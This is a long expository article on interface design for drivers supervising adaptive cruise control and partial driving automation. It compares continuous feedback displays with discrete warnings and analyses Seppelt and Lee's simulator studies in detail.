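# Continuous feedback and discrete warnings for drivers supervising imperfect vehicle automation

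## What drivers must do when a car controls its own speed and steering

Many cars can now control their own speed, and a growing number can also steer. Nearly all of them still need a driver who watches the road and takes over when the automation cannot handle a situation. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined this supervisory role since the 1990s, and much of their work concerns the interface between car and driver. A car can continuously display what its automation is doing, sound a warning only when something goes wrong, remind the driver to pay attention, or combine these approaches. Which approach helps depends on what the driver has to do and what mistakes drivers tend to make.

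### From cruise control to partial automation

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is the simplest of these systems. On an empty road it holds a set speed, like ordinary cruise control. When the car approaches a slower one, sensors estimate the distance and difference in speed, and the system eases off the accelerator or brakes to keep a set gap. Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2008) say in *Rear-End Crash Avoidance System (RECAS) Algorithms and Alerting Strategies* that ACC responds to a braking car in roughly 0.3 seconds, which can be much faster than a typical driver. They add that engineers design ACC for convenience, not safety, so it does not use the full power of the brakes.

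Adaptive cruise control (ACC) controls a car's speed, and partial automation also controls its steering. On the industry's usual scale, maintained by the engineering association SAE International, ACC alone is Level 1 and partial automation is Level 2. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) states that the driver at both levels must still look out for hazards, supervise the system, decide whether it should be on, and take over immediately when necessary. Someone who stops watching the road with ACC on is still the driver and is neglecting these duties.

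In conditional automation, or Level 3, the car does all of the driving in set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person behind the wheel need not supervise but must respond to a request to take over. The most important difference for interfaces is that a Level 3 system must detect when it is reaching its limits and give notice in time. Level 1 and Level 2 systems are not required to do this, so they can pass their limits without any signal.

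Almost every assisted-driving system on the market is Level 2, according to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026), and some carmakers are retreating from Level 3. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping Level 3 from the revised 7 Series, partly because the manufacturer becomes liable once the car is in charge. A system's level is therefore a better guide to who is responsible for the driving than to what the car can do. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (2026) describes a Mercedes system that can drive through a city from starting point to destination. Mercedes still classes it as Level 2, and the driver must keep both hands on the wheel and be ready to take over throughout.

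### Two ways to reach a limit

An operating limit is a boundary beyond which the automation cannot cope, such as the hardest braking it can apply. The ACC in the simulator that Lee and colleagues used could slow the car at no more than 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. The limit in Seppelt and Lee's *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (2006) was 0.28 g. In the hardest stops of the 2008 experiment, the car ahead braked at 0.7 g, far beyond what either system could match.

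The other limit on ACC is what its sensors can detect. Heavy rain weakens a radar signal, and if the radar loses the car ahead, the ACC stops responding to it and the gap can shrink. Seppelt and Lee explain that this is harder to supervise than hard braking by the car ahead, which the driver can see through the windscreen, because the car ahead does nothing unusual when a sensor drops out. Rain makes a failure more likely, but the driver cannot tell from rain alone whether one has happened.

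Camera-based systems can also fail in poor visibility. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. In some, it had lost track of the car ahead or never detected it. The investigation is still open, and NHTSA requested more data from Tesla in July in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

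### Time headway and time to collision

Time headway and time to collision both describe how close a following car is to danger. Time headway is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the following car's speed, which gives the time the following car needs to reach the spot where the other vehicle is now. Time to collision is the same distance divided by the closing speed, which gives the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. Serafin, McLaughlin and Farber, in *ACC Human Factors Issues*, concluded from track and highway tests in 1998 that headway settings of 1 to 2 seconds may suit most drivers.

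Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), one 45 metres behind the other. The headway is 1.5 seconds, and the time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing. Then the car ahead brakes at 0.7 g, and the following car's ACC instantly brakes at its maximum of 0.28 g.

| Seconds after braking starts | Gap (m) | Own speed (m/s) | Closing speed (m/s) | Time headway (s) | Time to collision (s) |
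|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 0 | 1.5 | infinite |
| 1 | 42.9 | 27.3 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 36.8 | 24.5 | 8.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 26.5 | 21.8 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 19.0 | 16.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Headway barely changes for two seconds, and even rises slightly at first, because the following car is slowing too. Over the same period, time to collision falls from infinity to 4.5 seconds. That figure overestimates the time left, because it assumes a constant closing speed and the closing speed is still growing. If the driver did nothing, the cars would collide about 2.7 seconds later, at roughly 60 km/h.

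### The supervisor's task

The driver first has to watch the road and whatever the car displays about itself. The driver then has to notice when a limit of the system is approaching, decide whether the system will manage alone, and if not, take over by braking, steering or switching it off. A delay at any step leaves less time for the steps after it.

Drivers can find it hard to notice that a car ahead is braking because, as Lee and colleagues note, they are fairly insensitive to the way it grows in their view during the first moments. Deciding when to take over requires knowledge the driver may not have. Canellas and Haga (2020) argue in *Unsafe At Any Level* that Level 2 leaves the driver to judge when to disengage a system whose workings are mostly hidden. Drivers who do see the problem can still fail to intervene successfully. In a 1997 experiment that Seppelt and Lee cite, an ACC accelerated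 unexpectedly during routine driving, and a third of the cases ended in a collision.

Drivers can avoid some of this pressure. A driver who sees dense, jerky traffic ahead can switch off ACC before anyone brakes hard. This proactive intervention comes before the automation reaches its limit, so the driver doesn't have to respond within two or three seconds.

Long periods of good performance make it harder for drivers to supervise the car. Canellas and Haga cite research from the 1950s that found people cannot keep up pure monitoring for long. Workload stays very low for most of a trip and then jumps, just when the driver has lost track of the situation. Drivers whose cars have followed traffic smoothly for months have also had little practice dealing with failures, because they have hardly ever seen one. The article is an opinion piece that draws heavily on aviation, but flight crews have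 training that car owners lack, so I expect the problem to be worse on the road.

The evidence from drivers is less uniform than the theory. In October 2026 a Tesla entered a closed Californian freeway and hit a parked police car. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on, although Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that nobody had confirmed the system was active. By contrast, NHTSA's *Evaluation of Adaptive Cruise Control Interface Requirements*, a simulator study by Moeckli, Brown and colleagues (2015), found that trust rose with experience but drivers did not appear to become more complacent. Only one of the early adopters failed to respond to alerts in critical events. However, a simulator session is a weak test of boredom because it cannot reproduce a year of uneventful commuting.

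### Reliance, trust and mental models

Reliance means letting the automation do part of the driving, such as leaving adaptive cruise control (ACC) on while reading a road sign. Researchers infer it from how much drivers use the system, how closely they monitor it and when they intervene. Reliance is appropriate when drivers use the automation where it performs well and take over where it does not. For example, a driver might keep ACC on in light, steady traffic and switch it off when cars ahead start to brake and bunch up.

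Drivers can rely on automation too much or too little. Misuse is relying on a system beyond what it can handle, such as leaving adaptive cruise control (ACC) on in a downpour that keeps blinding the radar. Disuse is rejecting help that would have worked, as when a driver whose ACC once braked sharply for no reason never turns it on again, even on the quiet motorways where it works best.

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so a driver can trust ACC without using it, for instance when too busy to switch it on. Calibrated trust matches what the automation can do. A driver with calibrated trust expects ACC to follow a car that slows gently, but not to handle an emergency stop. Overtrust, which is trust that exceeds the system's ability, tends to produce misuse, and distrust tends to produce disuse.

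Lee and See argue that trust should follow the automation's ability from moment to moment, not just match it on average, so that trust drops when the rain starts and recovers when the road dries. They also argue that trust draws on knowledge of what the automation does, how it works and why its designers built it. Months of smooth trips teach drivers plenty about what the automation does, but very little about how it works or why it was built.

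A mental model is the driver's understanding of how the automation works and when it fails. If a car's ACC does not detect stopped vehicles, an accurate model includes that limitation, but only two participants in the study by Moeckli and colleagues knew this about their own cars. Seppelt and Lee cite a 1995 experiment in which drivers approaching a stationary queue failed to intervene because they believed the ACC would deal with it.

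### Three families of interface

Continuous feedback is information about the automation's state that is always present and changes with the situation. A driver might see a shape on a dashboard screen that moves and grows as the car gets closer to the one ahead, or hear a soft tone that varies with distance. Ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) displays offer much less. Perrier, Louw and Carsten, in *Usability testing of three visual HMIs for assisted driving*, observe that carmakers' designs vary widely but all give the same limited amount of information.

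A discrete warning stays off until some threshold is crossed, when an icon lights up, usually with a sound. Lee and colleagues also tried a vibrating seat and a brief pulse of the brakes. The driver learns that something is wrong, but not necessarily what. How a warning is presented can also matter to regulators. Electrek (2026) reports that NHTSA has asked Tesla to justify a 2024 change that turned its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

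Reminders are about what the driver must do. An attention reminder responds to the driver's behaviour. For example, the car may show a message and then beep after the driver has looked away from the road for several seconds. The international rules for advanced Level 2 systems allow hands-free motorway driving but require constant driver monitoring, according to S&P Global. A context-specific reminder responds to road conditions. When heavy rain starts, the screen might read "Heavy rain: check the distance to the car ahead". Some messages are the same regardless of the road or the driver's behaviour, such as the instruction to "be prepared to take over at any time" that Tesla's Autopilot has given drivers whenever they switched it on.

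### What researchers measure

Brake reaction time is the time from the start of an event to the driver's first press of the brake pedal. It suits tests of warnings, but it doesn't capture earlier actions, such as switching off ACC a minute before the event. A fast response also isn't always a good one. In a small study that Lee and colleagues cite, one of the seven participants produced 40 percent of the braking responses to inappropriate alerts.

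Headway at braking shows how much room the driver had left but not how fast the gap was closing, so many experiments also report the minimum time to collision. A driver who brakes late and hard can still have a long minimum time, even if the car behind could not have braked as hard.

Collisions are the outcome that matters, but there are rarely enough of them to compare interfaces. Lee and colleagues exposed each of their 60 drivers to two severe events in 35 minutes, far more than a normal trip would bring. With 12 drivers per group, that still gave only 24 chances of a crash for each interface. Crash records from real roads have gaps too. NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of the FSD crashes the agency was counting.

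Eye-tracking cameras record where drivers look and for how long, but a driver can glance at the road without taking anything in. A long look at a display may be useful monitoring or distraction. Logs of how long drivers keep ACC on are similarly ambiguous, because heavy use is appropriate in some traffic and misuse in other traffic.

Questionnaires measure things that instruments cannot, such as trust, workload and the driver's mental model. But they record attitudes and beliefs rather than behavior, so a driver who correctly answers a question about stopped vehicles may still brake too late for one.

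## Why a warning can hide its own cause

The idea that people should always be able to see what their automation is doing comes largely from aviation. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argued that autopilots work well in normal conditions but give the crew too little feedback, so the crew is unprepared when a situation goes beyond what the equipment can handle. He disagreed with critics in the 1980s, who often blamed accidents in cockpits and industrial plants on too much automation.

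### Norman's argument about silent automation

One of Norman's cases is a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The lost thrust would have swung the nose to the right, but the autopilot kept correcting until it reached its limit. The crew then had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. ACC can mask a problem in a similar way, by braking harder as the car ahead slows. The driver at least feels the braking, but can't tell from the feel of 0.28 g whether it will be enough.

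In another case, from a 1987 incident report, an autopilot was holding an airliner level while fuel poured out of one wing. The second officer noticed that a tank was losing fuel although no engine was supposed to be drawing from it, and he mentioned this without knowing the cause. The captain sent him to look out of a cabin window and then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. The autopilot had been turning it to offset the uneven weight.

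Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed control to a first officer instead of an autopilot. The first officer would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would have started looking for the reason.

He also describes a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane approached a Cape Cod airport too low. The first officer told the captain, who did not answer. Because this captain hardly ever answered, the first officer did not realise that the captain was incapacitated, possibly dead. An interface that stays blank until something fails has the same weakness, because a blank screen may mean either that all is well or that the fault detector has stopped working.

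These cases support a constant display less than they first appear to. The autopilot moved the cockpit controls, so the turned wheel continuously displayed the correction. None of the three crew members sitting near it noticed until the fuel gauge gave them a reason to look. When Norman took part in an informal re-run of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer also missed the wheel, even though he had read the accident report. The imagined first officer speaks only when the corrections become unusual and describes what is unusual about them, which is closer to an informative warning than to a gauge.

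Norman objected to instruments that each have a single threshold and a buzzer, because such alarms multiply and are often unreliable. He wanted continual feedback instead, like the talk of a crew working through a problem, but he conceded that nobody yet knew how to build it. Existing attempts irritated people as much as they informed them. Designers also had little reason to try, because an autopilot flies just as well whether or not the crew can follow what it is doing. In a later essay, Norman applied the argument to automated cars, writing that automation is most dangerous when it does most of the job, because its supervisors become complacent.

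### Purpose, process and performance

Lee and See divide what people need to know about automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, including whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, including whether the driver is using it as intended.

A driver whose ACC has held a steady gap all morning has evidence of its performance. Process information includes how it detects the car ahead, which is by radar, and its braking limit of 0.28 g. Its purpose is convenience, not emergency braking. People can reason from one kind of information to another, so a driver who knows the braking limit can work out what will happen in a hard stop without having experienced one. Lee and See argue that trust based on only one kind of information can be fragile.

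A bare alarm provides evidence about performance, and only once performance has become inadequate. It stays off whether the ACC brakes at 0.05 g or 0.27 g, so the driver never learns how close an ordinary stop came to the limit. Lee and See define resolution as how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A driver who depends on the alarm has little evidence for making those distinctions.

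Seppelt (2009), in *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, applied these ideas to driving. She hypothesized that continuously showing drivers how the automation's performance is changing relative to its operating limits would give them more accurate mental models and better calibrated trust. Lee and See add that the information must suit the way people form trust, which depends on feelings and associations as well as analysis. An owner's manual may explain how rain weakens a radar signal, but that explanation is little help to someone driving through a downpour.

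### Ecological interface design

Ecological interface design is a method for choosing what information to display and presenting it so that people can take it in quickly. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed it for complex systems such as process plants, where operators may face faults that no designer foresaw. Designers cannot create specific alarms for these faults, so the method starts from the constraints on the system, such as physical laws and equipment limits, and shows where the system stands in relation to them. An unforeseen fault may then appear on the display as a broken constraint.

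For ACC, Seppelt and Lee began with the driver's tasks, which are to keep a gap, assess the situation and avoid a collision. Those tasks depend on time headway, time to collision and the difference in speed between the two cars. They combined these quantities into a shape that moves and grows against fixed lines marking the ACC's limits. It is designed so that its overall form changes noticeably when the combination becomes dangerous, and the driver does not have to read three numbers and interpret them together.

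Some evidence for the method comes from a study in which Vicente had experts and novices watch sequences of events in a simulated thermal-hydraulic system on two displays. One showed only the physical components, and the other also showed variables describing the system's higher-level functions. People remembered the variables most critical to diagnosis better with the second display. That is encouraging, but people may remember a variable without acting on it in time, and drivers can't study a screen for as long as plant operators can.

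Seppelt and Lee also discuss a 2003 proposal by Goodrich and Boer that would make a display less necessary. Engineers would match the ACC's limits to the headway and time to collision at which drivers naturally switch from following to braking. Drivers would then tend to take over at the right moment out of habit. The system would need some tuning for individual drivers, and it would probably not help with a radar failure, which has no natural boundary that the driver can see.

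### The case for showing only exceptions

The opposite approach, display-by-exception, shows information only when the automation fails and needs immediate attention, because constant information would distract people from their main task. Seppelt and Lee attribute it to a 1994 NASA report by Palmer and Abbott on how people recognise faults in aircraft systems. Distraction is an even greater concern in cars. A pilot in cruise can often study an engine gauge for five seconds, but a car at 25 metres per second travels 125 metres in that time.

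The approach did well in a cockpit experiment. *Evaluation of Advanced Displays for Engine Monitoring and Control* (Summers, 1993) tested three engine displays with 12 pilots in a simulator of the MD-11 airliner. The standard display showed the engine readings continuously. The second, also continuous, showed how far each reading was from the value predicted by a computer model of the engine. The third, a display-by-exception version, normally showed little except thrust, and brought up an engine's readings when one differed from its predicted value by more than 10 percent.

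Pilots missed 10 of 96 faults with the standard display and none with either of the others. All ten lacked an alert, and five were cases of a slow oil loss that required no action from the pilot. Seven of the 12 pilots found the display-by-exception version easiest to use overall, and one chose the continuous display of deviations.

This complicates the case for continuous feedback, because the always-on gauges did worst, including on a gradual drift of the kind that worried Norman. Both of the better displays compared the engine's actual behavior with its expected behavior. That comparison, which is also central to ecological interface design, seems to have mattered more than whether the readings were always visible.

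Four pilots also felt out of the monitoring loop with display-by-exception, and three disliked being unable to see a trend before it reached 10 percent. The experiment couldn't reproduce the long wait for a rare fault, because eight of the nine trials with each display contained a fault.

An exception display also depends on the system detecting its own problem, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving did not always do so in the poor-visibility crashes that NHTSA is investigating. A continuous display using the same cameras would have had the same limitation, but a driver who can see a car through the windscreen and none on the display has at least a chance of noticing the mismatch.

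### One tone for a hard stop and a lost radar signal

A worked example shows what an alarm alone can leave out. Two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 37.5 metres apart, a headway of 1.5 seconds. The leader brakes at 0.5 g. The follower's ACC brakes immediately, but only at its 0.28 g limit, so the closing speed grows by 2.16 metres per second every second. After *t* seconds, the closing speed is 2.16*t* metres per second and the gap is 37.5 − 1.08*t*² metres.

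Suppose an alarm sounds when the time to collision falls to 4 seconds. That happens when

(37.5 − 1.08*t*²) / 2.16*t* = 4,

which gives a *t* of about 3.1 seconds. By then the gap is 27 metres and the cars are closing at 6.7 metres per second. Yet the ACC reached its limit at the very start. For three seconds it was already braking as hard as it could, and the driver had only the view ahead and the feel of the brakes from which to judge that this was not enough.

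If the driver did nothing, the follower would hit the stopped leader after about 6.1 seconds, at roughly 30 km/h. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a driver who recognised the problem at the start could stop in time by braking at 0.33 g, only slightly harder than the ACC was already braking, but one who waited for the alarm would need 0.51 g, about as hard as the leader braked.

Then suppose the carmaker uses the same tone when heavy rain blocks the radar. The car ahead hasn't braked, but the ACC no longer detects it and may speed up, as the system in Seppelt and Lee's simulator did. The driver needs to take over speed control, widen the gap gently and leave the ACC off until the rain eases. Braking hard on a wet road could lead to a collision from behind.

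In the hard stop, the driver can see from the lead car's brake lights why the tone sounded. In the rain, the driver looks up, sees the car ahead driving normally, and could reasonably conclude that the alarm was false and leave the ACC on.

Drivers may avoid some of this danger by using ACC less in bad weather. In the 2005 simulator study *Driver Distraction and Reliance*, Seppelt, Lees and Lee found that drivers relied on ACC less in rain than in heavy traffic. In heavy traffic, where the limit was ACC's braking, relying on it slowed their response to the car ahead.

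### Why most alarms can be false

Even a sensitive alarm will give mostly false warnings if hazards are rare enough. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 driving situations is a hazard, and that an alarm sounds in 95 percent of hazards and 1 percent of safe situations. In 100,000 situations there would be 100 hazards, and the alarm would sound for 95 of them. It would also sound in 999 of the 99,900 safe situations. Of the 1,094 alarms in total, about 9 percent would signal a hazard.

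Better detection barely raises the share of alarms that are real, which would still be about 9 percent if the alarm caught every hazard. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1 percent, would raise that share to almost half. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Drivers will not resent every alarm that the calculation counts as false, because a warning about a gap that was closing may seem sensible even if no crash would have followed.

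Lee and See report that people tend to respond to warnings more slowly when some are false. In a 1995 experiment they cite, gossip counteracted this delay when it made false alarms seem rarer than they were. People apparently responded to their beliefs about the alarm as well as to their own experience of it.

A driver who can see why an alarm sounded may be able to tell real alarms from false ones. Suppose this lets the driver dismiss nine in ten false alarms and no real ones. About 100 false alarms would then remain alongside the 95 real ones, the same improvement as cutting the sensor's false-alarm rate tenfold. A driver who hears only a tone and can't find its cause on the road has no basis for telling them apart.

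### Better warnings and the cost of a glance

The tone in the braking example could sound at the start instead of 3.1 seconds later, because the ACC's software can register when it is braking at its maximum. But an alarm set to the braking limit would also sound in situations that the ACC can handle. If the leader braked at 0.5 g for one second and then held its speed, the alarm would sound even though the gap would shrink by only about 2 metres before the ACC matched speeds again. Earlier warnings therefore tend to bring more unnecessary ones.

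A warning can also name its cause. "Car ahead braking hard" and "Radar blocked by rain" call for different responses, and few drivers would confuse them. NASA's *Engine monitoring display study* provides some support for naming the cause. Ten pilots each flew 15 simulated scenarios, and they detected problems faster when alert messages named the engine reading involved. Naming the cause largely answers the objection about the ambiguous tone. But the system still has to diagnose the problem correctly, and a driver with three seconds left has little time to read.

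An alert may prompt drivers to brake even if they misunderstand the system. Most drivers in the 2015 study by Moeckli and colleagues responded to ACC alerts without knowing that their systems did not detect stopped vehicles. Not knowing this becomes dangerous when the system gives no alert for a stopped vehicle.

Continuous displays require attention. In the braking example, a driver who spent one second reading a display after the leader braked, and then took 1.5 seconds to react, would need to brake at 0.35 g, still much less than the 0.51 g needed after the alarm. But a driver who checks the display every ten seconds makes 360 glances an hour. Almost none of them will coincide with a hard stop, and during any one of them a pedestrian could appear or a car could swerve. Sound or vibration could inform drivers without making them look away from the road, although a continuous sound may be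 annoying.

Seppelt and Lee reply that the uneventful glances are useful because they teach drivers how the automation normally behaves in many ordinary situations, so drivers can recognise trouble before a warning would come. They also cite a 2003 experiment with a different kind of automated aid. People relied on it more appropriately when they had information about why it could fail, and also when they received continuous feedback on its performance. That result supports continuous feedback, but it also supports explaining why automation can fail, which a warning can do.

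### What each side expects an experiment to find

Supporters of continuous feedback expect it to change what drivers do before anything goes wrong. Seppelt and Lee also expected their display to make monitoring easier for drivers, leaving them more capacity for a second task. *Detection of new in-path targets*, a study of ACC for stop-and-go traffic, predicted that drivers would notice newly detected vehicles better with a continuous radar-style picture than with simpler displays. Supporters of display-by-exception expect the extra information to compete with the road for attention.

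| What the experiment measures | Prediction for continuous feedback | Prediction for display-by-exception |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive intervention | Drivers switch ACC off before its limit more often | A continuous display adds little if warnings come in time |
| Response to hard braking ahead | Drivers brake earlier and keep a longer headway | A timely warning works at least as well, especially if the driver is looking away |
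| Response to a lost radar signal | Drivers do better if the display makes the loss obvious | Drivers do best with a warning that names the radar |
| Attention to the road and other tasks | Easier monitoring offsets the cost of glances | Drivers look away more and miss other hazards |
| Knowledge of the system's limits | Drivers give more accurate answers after using the display | A continuous display is not needed for a safe response |

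If one group of drivers has a continuous display and the other has nothing, better driving with the display shows that the information helped, but not that it had to be continuous. A fairer test would compare the display with an early warning that states its cause.

How often the automation fails also matters. Drivers who encounter a failure every minute or two have good reason to keep checking a display, and most of the alarms they hear will be real. On an ordinary commute, weeks may pass without a failure, so drivers may stop looking at the display, and most of the alarms they hear may be false.

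## Simulator tests of a continuous display of cruise-control limits

The two main tests of a continuous ACC display are simulator studies by Seppelt and Lee. The first, published online in 2006 and in print in 2007, compared drivers who had the display with drivers who did not. The second, published in 2019, compared continuous feedback with discrete warnings. ACC was the only automation in both studies.

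### How the display worked

In the 2007 experiment, the display was a yellow shape on a 7-inch screen mounted on the dashboard, about 11 degrees below the driver's line of sight and 8 degrees to the side. Time headway set the shape's position, so it sank towards the bottom of the screen as headway shortened and left the screen when headway exceeded 7 seconds. Closing speed set its width, and its height depended on the inverse of time to collision.

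Time to collision is infinite when the gap is steady, so its inverse, which is then zero, is easier to draw. The inverse rises to 0.05 when a collision is 20 seconds away and to 0.5 when it is 2 seconds away. The shape stayed at a minimum height until time to collision fell below 20 seconds, then grew taller as the danger increased.

While the driver's car was closing in on the car ahead, or matching its speed, the shape was a triangle pointing down, like a yield sign. When the car ahead pulled away, the point widened into an edge to form a trapezoid, which Seppelt and Lee intended to look harmless. A dashed line near the bottom of the screen marked a headway of about 1.5 seconds. Other dashed lines marked the ACC's braking limit of 0.28 g, and if the shape grew past them, the ACC was already braking as hard as it could.

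In the earlier example of a leader braking at 0.7 g, headway hardly changed for the first two seconds, so the shape would barely move up or down. But it would start to widen immediately, and after about half a second, when time to collision drops below 20 seconds, it would also start to grow taller. A gauge that showed only headway would have looked normal for those two seconds.

As the rain grew heavier, the shape faded from bright yellow to pale yellow and then to light grey, to show that the information was becoming less reliable. When rain made the radar lose the car ahead, the shape froze, then jumped to its correct position when the signal came back.

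The researchers told drivers that the shape conveyed speed and distance, and pointed out its two forms and the dashed lines, but did not explain which quantities moved it or what the lines meant. Any benefit therefore came mostly from what drivers learned by watching the shape while they drove. This is a strength of the design, since few car owners study a manual.

### Forty-four failures in a drive

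Twenty-four people aged 25 to 40 took part, 12 with the display and 12 without. Each completed four 20-minute drives in a fixed-base simulator, which does not move with the simulated car. Two drives were manual, and in the other two, drivers could choose when to use ACC. One drive of each kind was on a rural road with periods of rain, and the other was on a freeway with periods of heavy traffic.

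Seppelt and Lee modelled the ACC on the one in the 2004 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. Their simulated system kept a 1.5-second headway behind another car and held 55 mph (89 km/h) on an empty road. The researchers told drivers about the 0.28 g braking limit and advised them to use ACC only where conditions allowed safe driving at a steady speed. These drivers probably knew more about their system's braking than many owners do.

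In the traffic spells, the car ahead repeatedly braked sharply, at 0.75 to 0.91 g for up to a second. In the rain, it changed speed gently, and the ACC failed because its radar lost the car for 0.5 to 5.3 seconds at a time. During each loss, the ACC accelerated towards 89 km/h as if the road were empty.

The failures had four levels of severity. The mildest was barely perceptible and left headway at about 1.5 seconds even if the driver did nothing. The worst cut headway to about 0.9 seconds, with a time to collision of 3.5 seconds in traffic and 4.5 seconds in rain. Within each spell, the failures grew more severe towards the middle and then milder, as they might when a storm passes.

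Each ACC drive contained up to 44 failures, all within 12 minutes of rain or heavy traffic, or about one every 16 seconds. A failure occurred only if ACC was on, so cautious drivers experienced fewer. Seppelt and Lee concede that no real 20-minute drive would have so many. They argue that their experiment may therefore underestimate the display's benefit, because people tend to neglect failures in automation that has long worked well, and that is when they most need help.

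The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because such frequent failures gave drivers a reason, absent on an ordinary commute, to keep checking the screen.

### Faster braking in heavy traffic

The display helped most in traffic. Drivers with it reacted faster, and about equally fast at every level of failure severity, while drivers without it took longer to brake as the failures became more severe (p = .017 for the difference in pattern). Drivers with the display also varied less in their responses and began braking at a headway close to 1.5 seconds, whereas the others let the gap shrink further first.

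Drivers without the display had five collisions, and drivers with it had none. Seppelt and Lee give a p-value of .025, which makes the result look stronger than it is. If the display made no difference, five independent collisions would all fall in the same group about 6 percent of the time, as often as five coin tosses all come up the same. The test also counts collisions rather than drivers, so a driver who crashed twice would count twice.

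It isn't obvious how the collisions happened, since even the worst traffic failure was supposed to end with nearly a second of headway if the driver left the ACC alone. Perhaps some drivers took over and misjudged the braking, or a second failure occurred before the gap had recovered from the first.

A bigger difficulty is the instruction to keep a headway of 1.5 seconds. Drivers earned a $5 bonus if they stayed within 0.15 seconds of it, and the bonus shrank with larger deviations, reaching zero beyond one second. The researchers also reminded them that the ACC kept exactly 1.5 seconds, so any departure was a sign of a problem. Seppelt and Lee accept that this may have made drivers detect failures faster than they would on a real road. They think it is unlikely to have favoured the display, because both groups had the same instruction.

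Only one group had a dashed line on a screen marking roughly 1.5 seconds. Those drivers could see at a glance whether they were on target, while the others had to judge it through the windscreen. Some of the steadier braking at 1.5 seconds may have occurred because people hold a target better when they have a gauge for it. On an ordinary road, drivers also choose their own gap and aren't paid to keep it.

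The results from manual driving fit this reading. With ACC off, drivers who had the display still braked at more consistent headways than drivers without it, in both rain and traffic. In the rain they also tended to brake later in response to the car ahead (p = .052) without letting the gap get significantly shorter, perhaps because they could see that there was still room. Seppelt and Lee regard these results as a further benefit of the display, and they would be a benefit to someone buying a car. But the results also make it harder to attribute the improvement with ACC on to a better understanding of what the ACC was doing.

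Drivers with the display also braked more often in traffic at every level of severity, which Seppelt and Lee count as a gain in safety. It surely was for the worst failures, but at the mildest level the ACC would have kept the headway at about 1.5 seconds by itself. A driver who braked there was taking over from a system that could handle the situation. That is closer to reacting to a false alarm than to appropriate reliance, although it does little harm if nobody is close behind.

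### Early and late takeovers

Seppelt and Lee wanted to know whether drivers took over before they had to, as well as how fast they braked. They used cluster analysis, a statistical method, to sort 163 takeovers made with either the brake pedal or the "Off" button into eight groups. They sorted them by the headway, time to collision and speeds at the moment of takeover, together with how hard the driver braked and how the car was accelerating. They classed four of the groups as safe and four as unsafe. The descriptions below show where most of the takeovers in each group occurred.

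| When drivers took over | Class | Average time to collision (s) | Takeovers without display | Takeovers with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, before the worst failures | Safe | 20.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Light rain | Safe | 19.8 | 16 | 17 |
| Traffic, with plenty of time left | Safe | 19.8 | 4 | 7 |
| Traffic, before the hardest braking | Safe | 9.4 | 2 | 9 |
| Rain, during the longest radar failures | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5 | 4 |
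| Traffic, during the hardest braking | Unsafe | 4.6 | 14 | 17 |
| Rain, close to a collision | Unsafe | 1.5 | 13 | 10 |
| Traffic, close to a collision | Unsafe | 1.4 | 17 | 18 |

Drivers with the display made 38 safe takeovers and drivers without it made 27, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .172). Each group made 49 unsafe takeovers. The display may therefore have led to more early takeovers, but it did not reduce late ones. In traffic, drivers with the display let the time to collision fall to about 1.4 seconds as often as drivers without it.

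The evidence for proactive intervention comes from the fourth row of the table, where drivers with the display made nine takeovers before the hardest braking and drivers without it made two. Seppelt and Lee report this difference as significant (p = .035), but it rests on only 11 takeovers. If each takeover were equally likely to come from a driver with or without the display, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6.5 percent of the time. They also found no significant effect of the display on how takeovers were distributed across all eight groups (p = .610). Because only one of eight comparisons stands out and the overall pattern doesn't, the result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next experiment.

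Drivers with the display may also have taken over more deliberately. In the two safe traffic groups, they used the "Off" button for 10 of their 16 takeovers, while drivers without it used the brake pedal for all six of theirs. Pressing the button is a choice to stop relying on the ACC, whereas a driver may brake because there is no time for anything else.

In the analysis of reaction times, drivers braked far more in traffic with the display than without it, yet the table lists 51 takeovers by brake pedal with the display and 52 without it, for rain and traffic combined. These results are hard to reconcile because pressing the brake always switched the ACC off, so one would expect a large difference in braking to appear in both counts.

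The display did not significantly change how much drivers used ACC when it was working. Outside the failures, they had it on about two-thirds of the time in both rain and traffic drives. During the failures, drivers in both groups used it less as severity increased. They also used it less in the second half of a spell than in the first, even when the failures were equally severe.

This lag resembles results from other kinds of automation, where people's reliance recovers more slowly than the automation does. These drivers fell short of Lee and See's ideal, in which trust recovers when the road dries. Their slowness is partly understandable, because a driver who has just experienced a run of failures cannot know that the failures have passed.

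### Why the display did not help in rain

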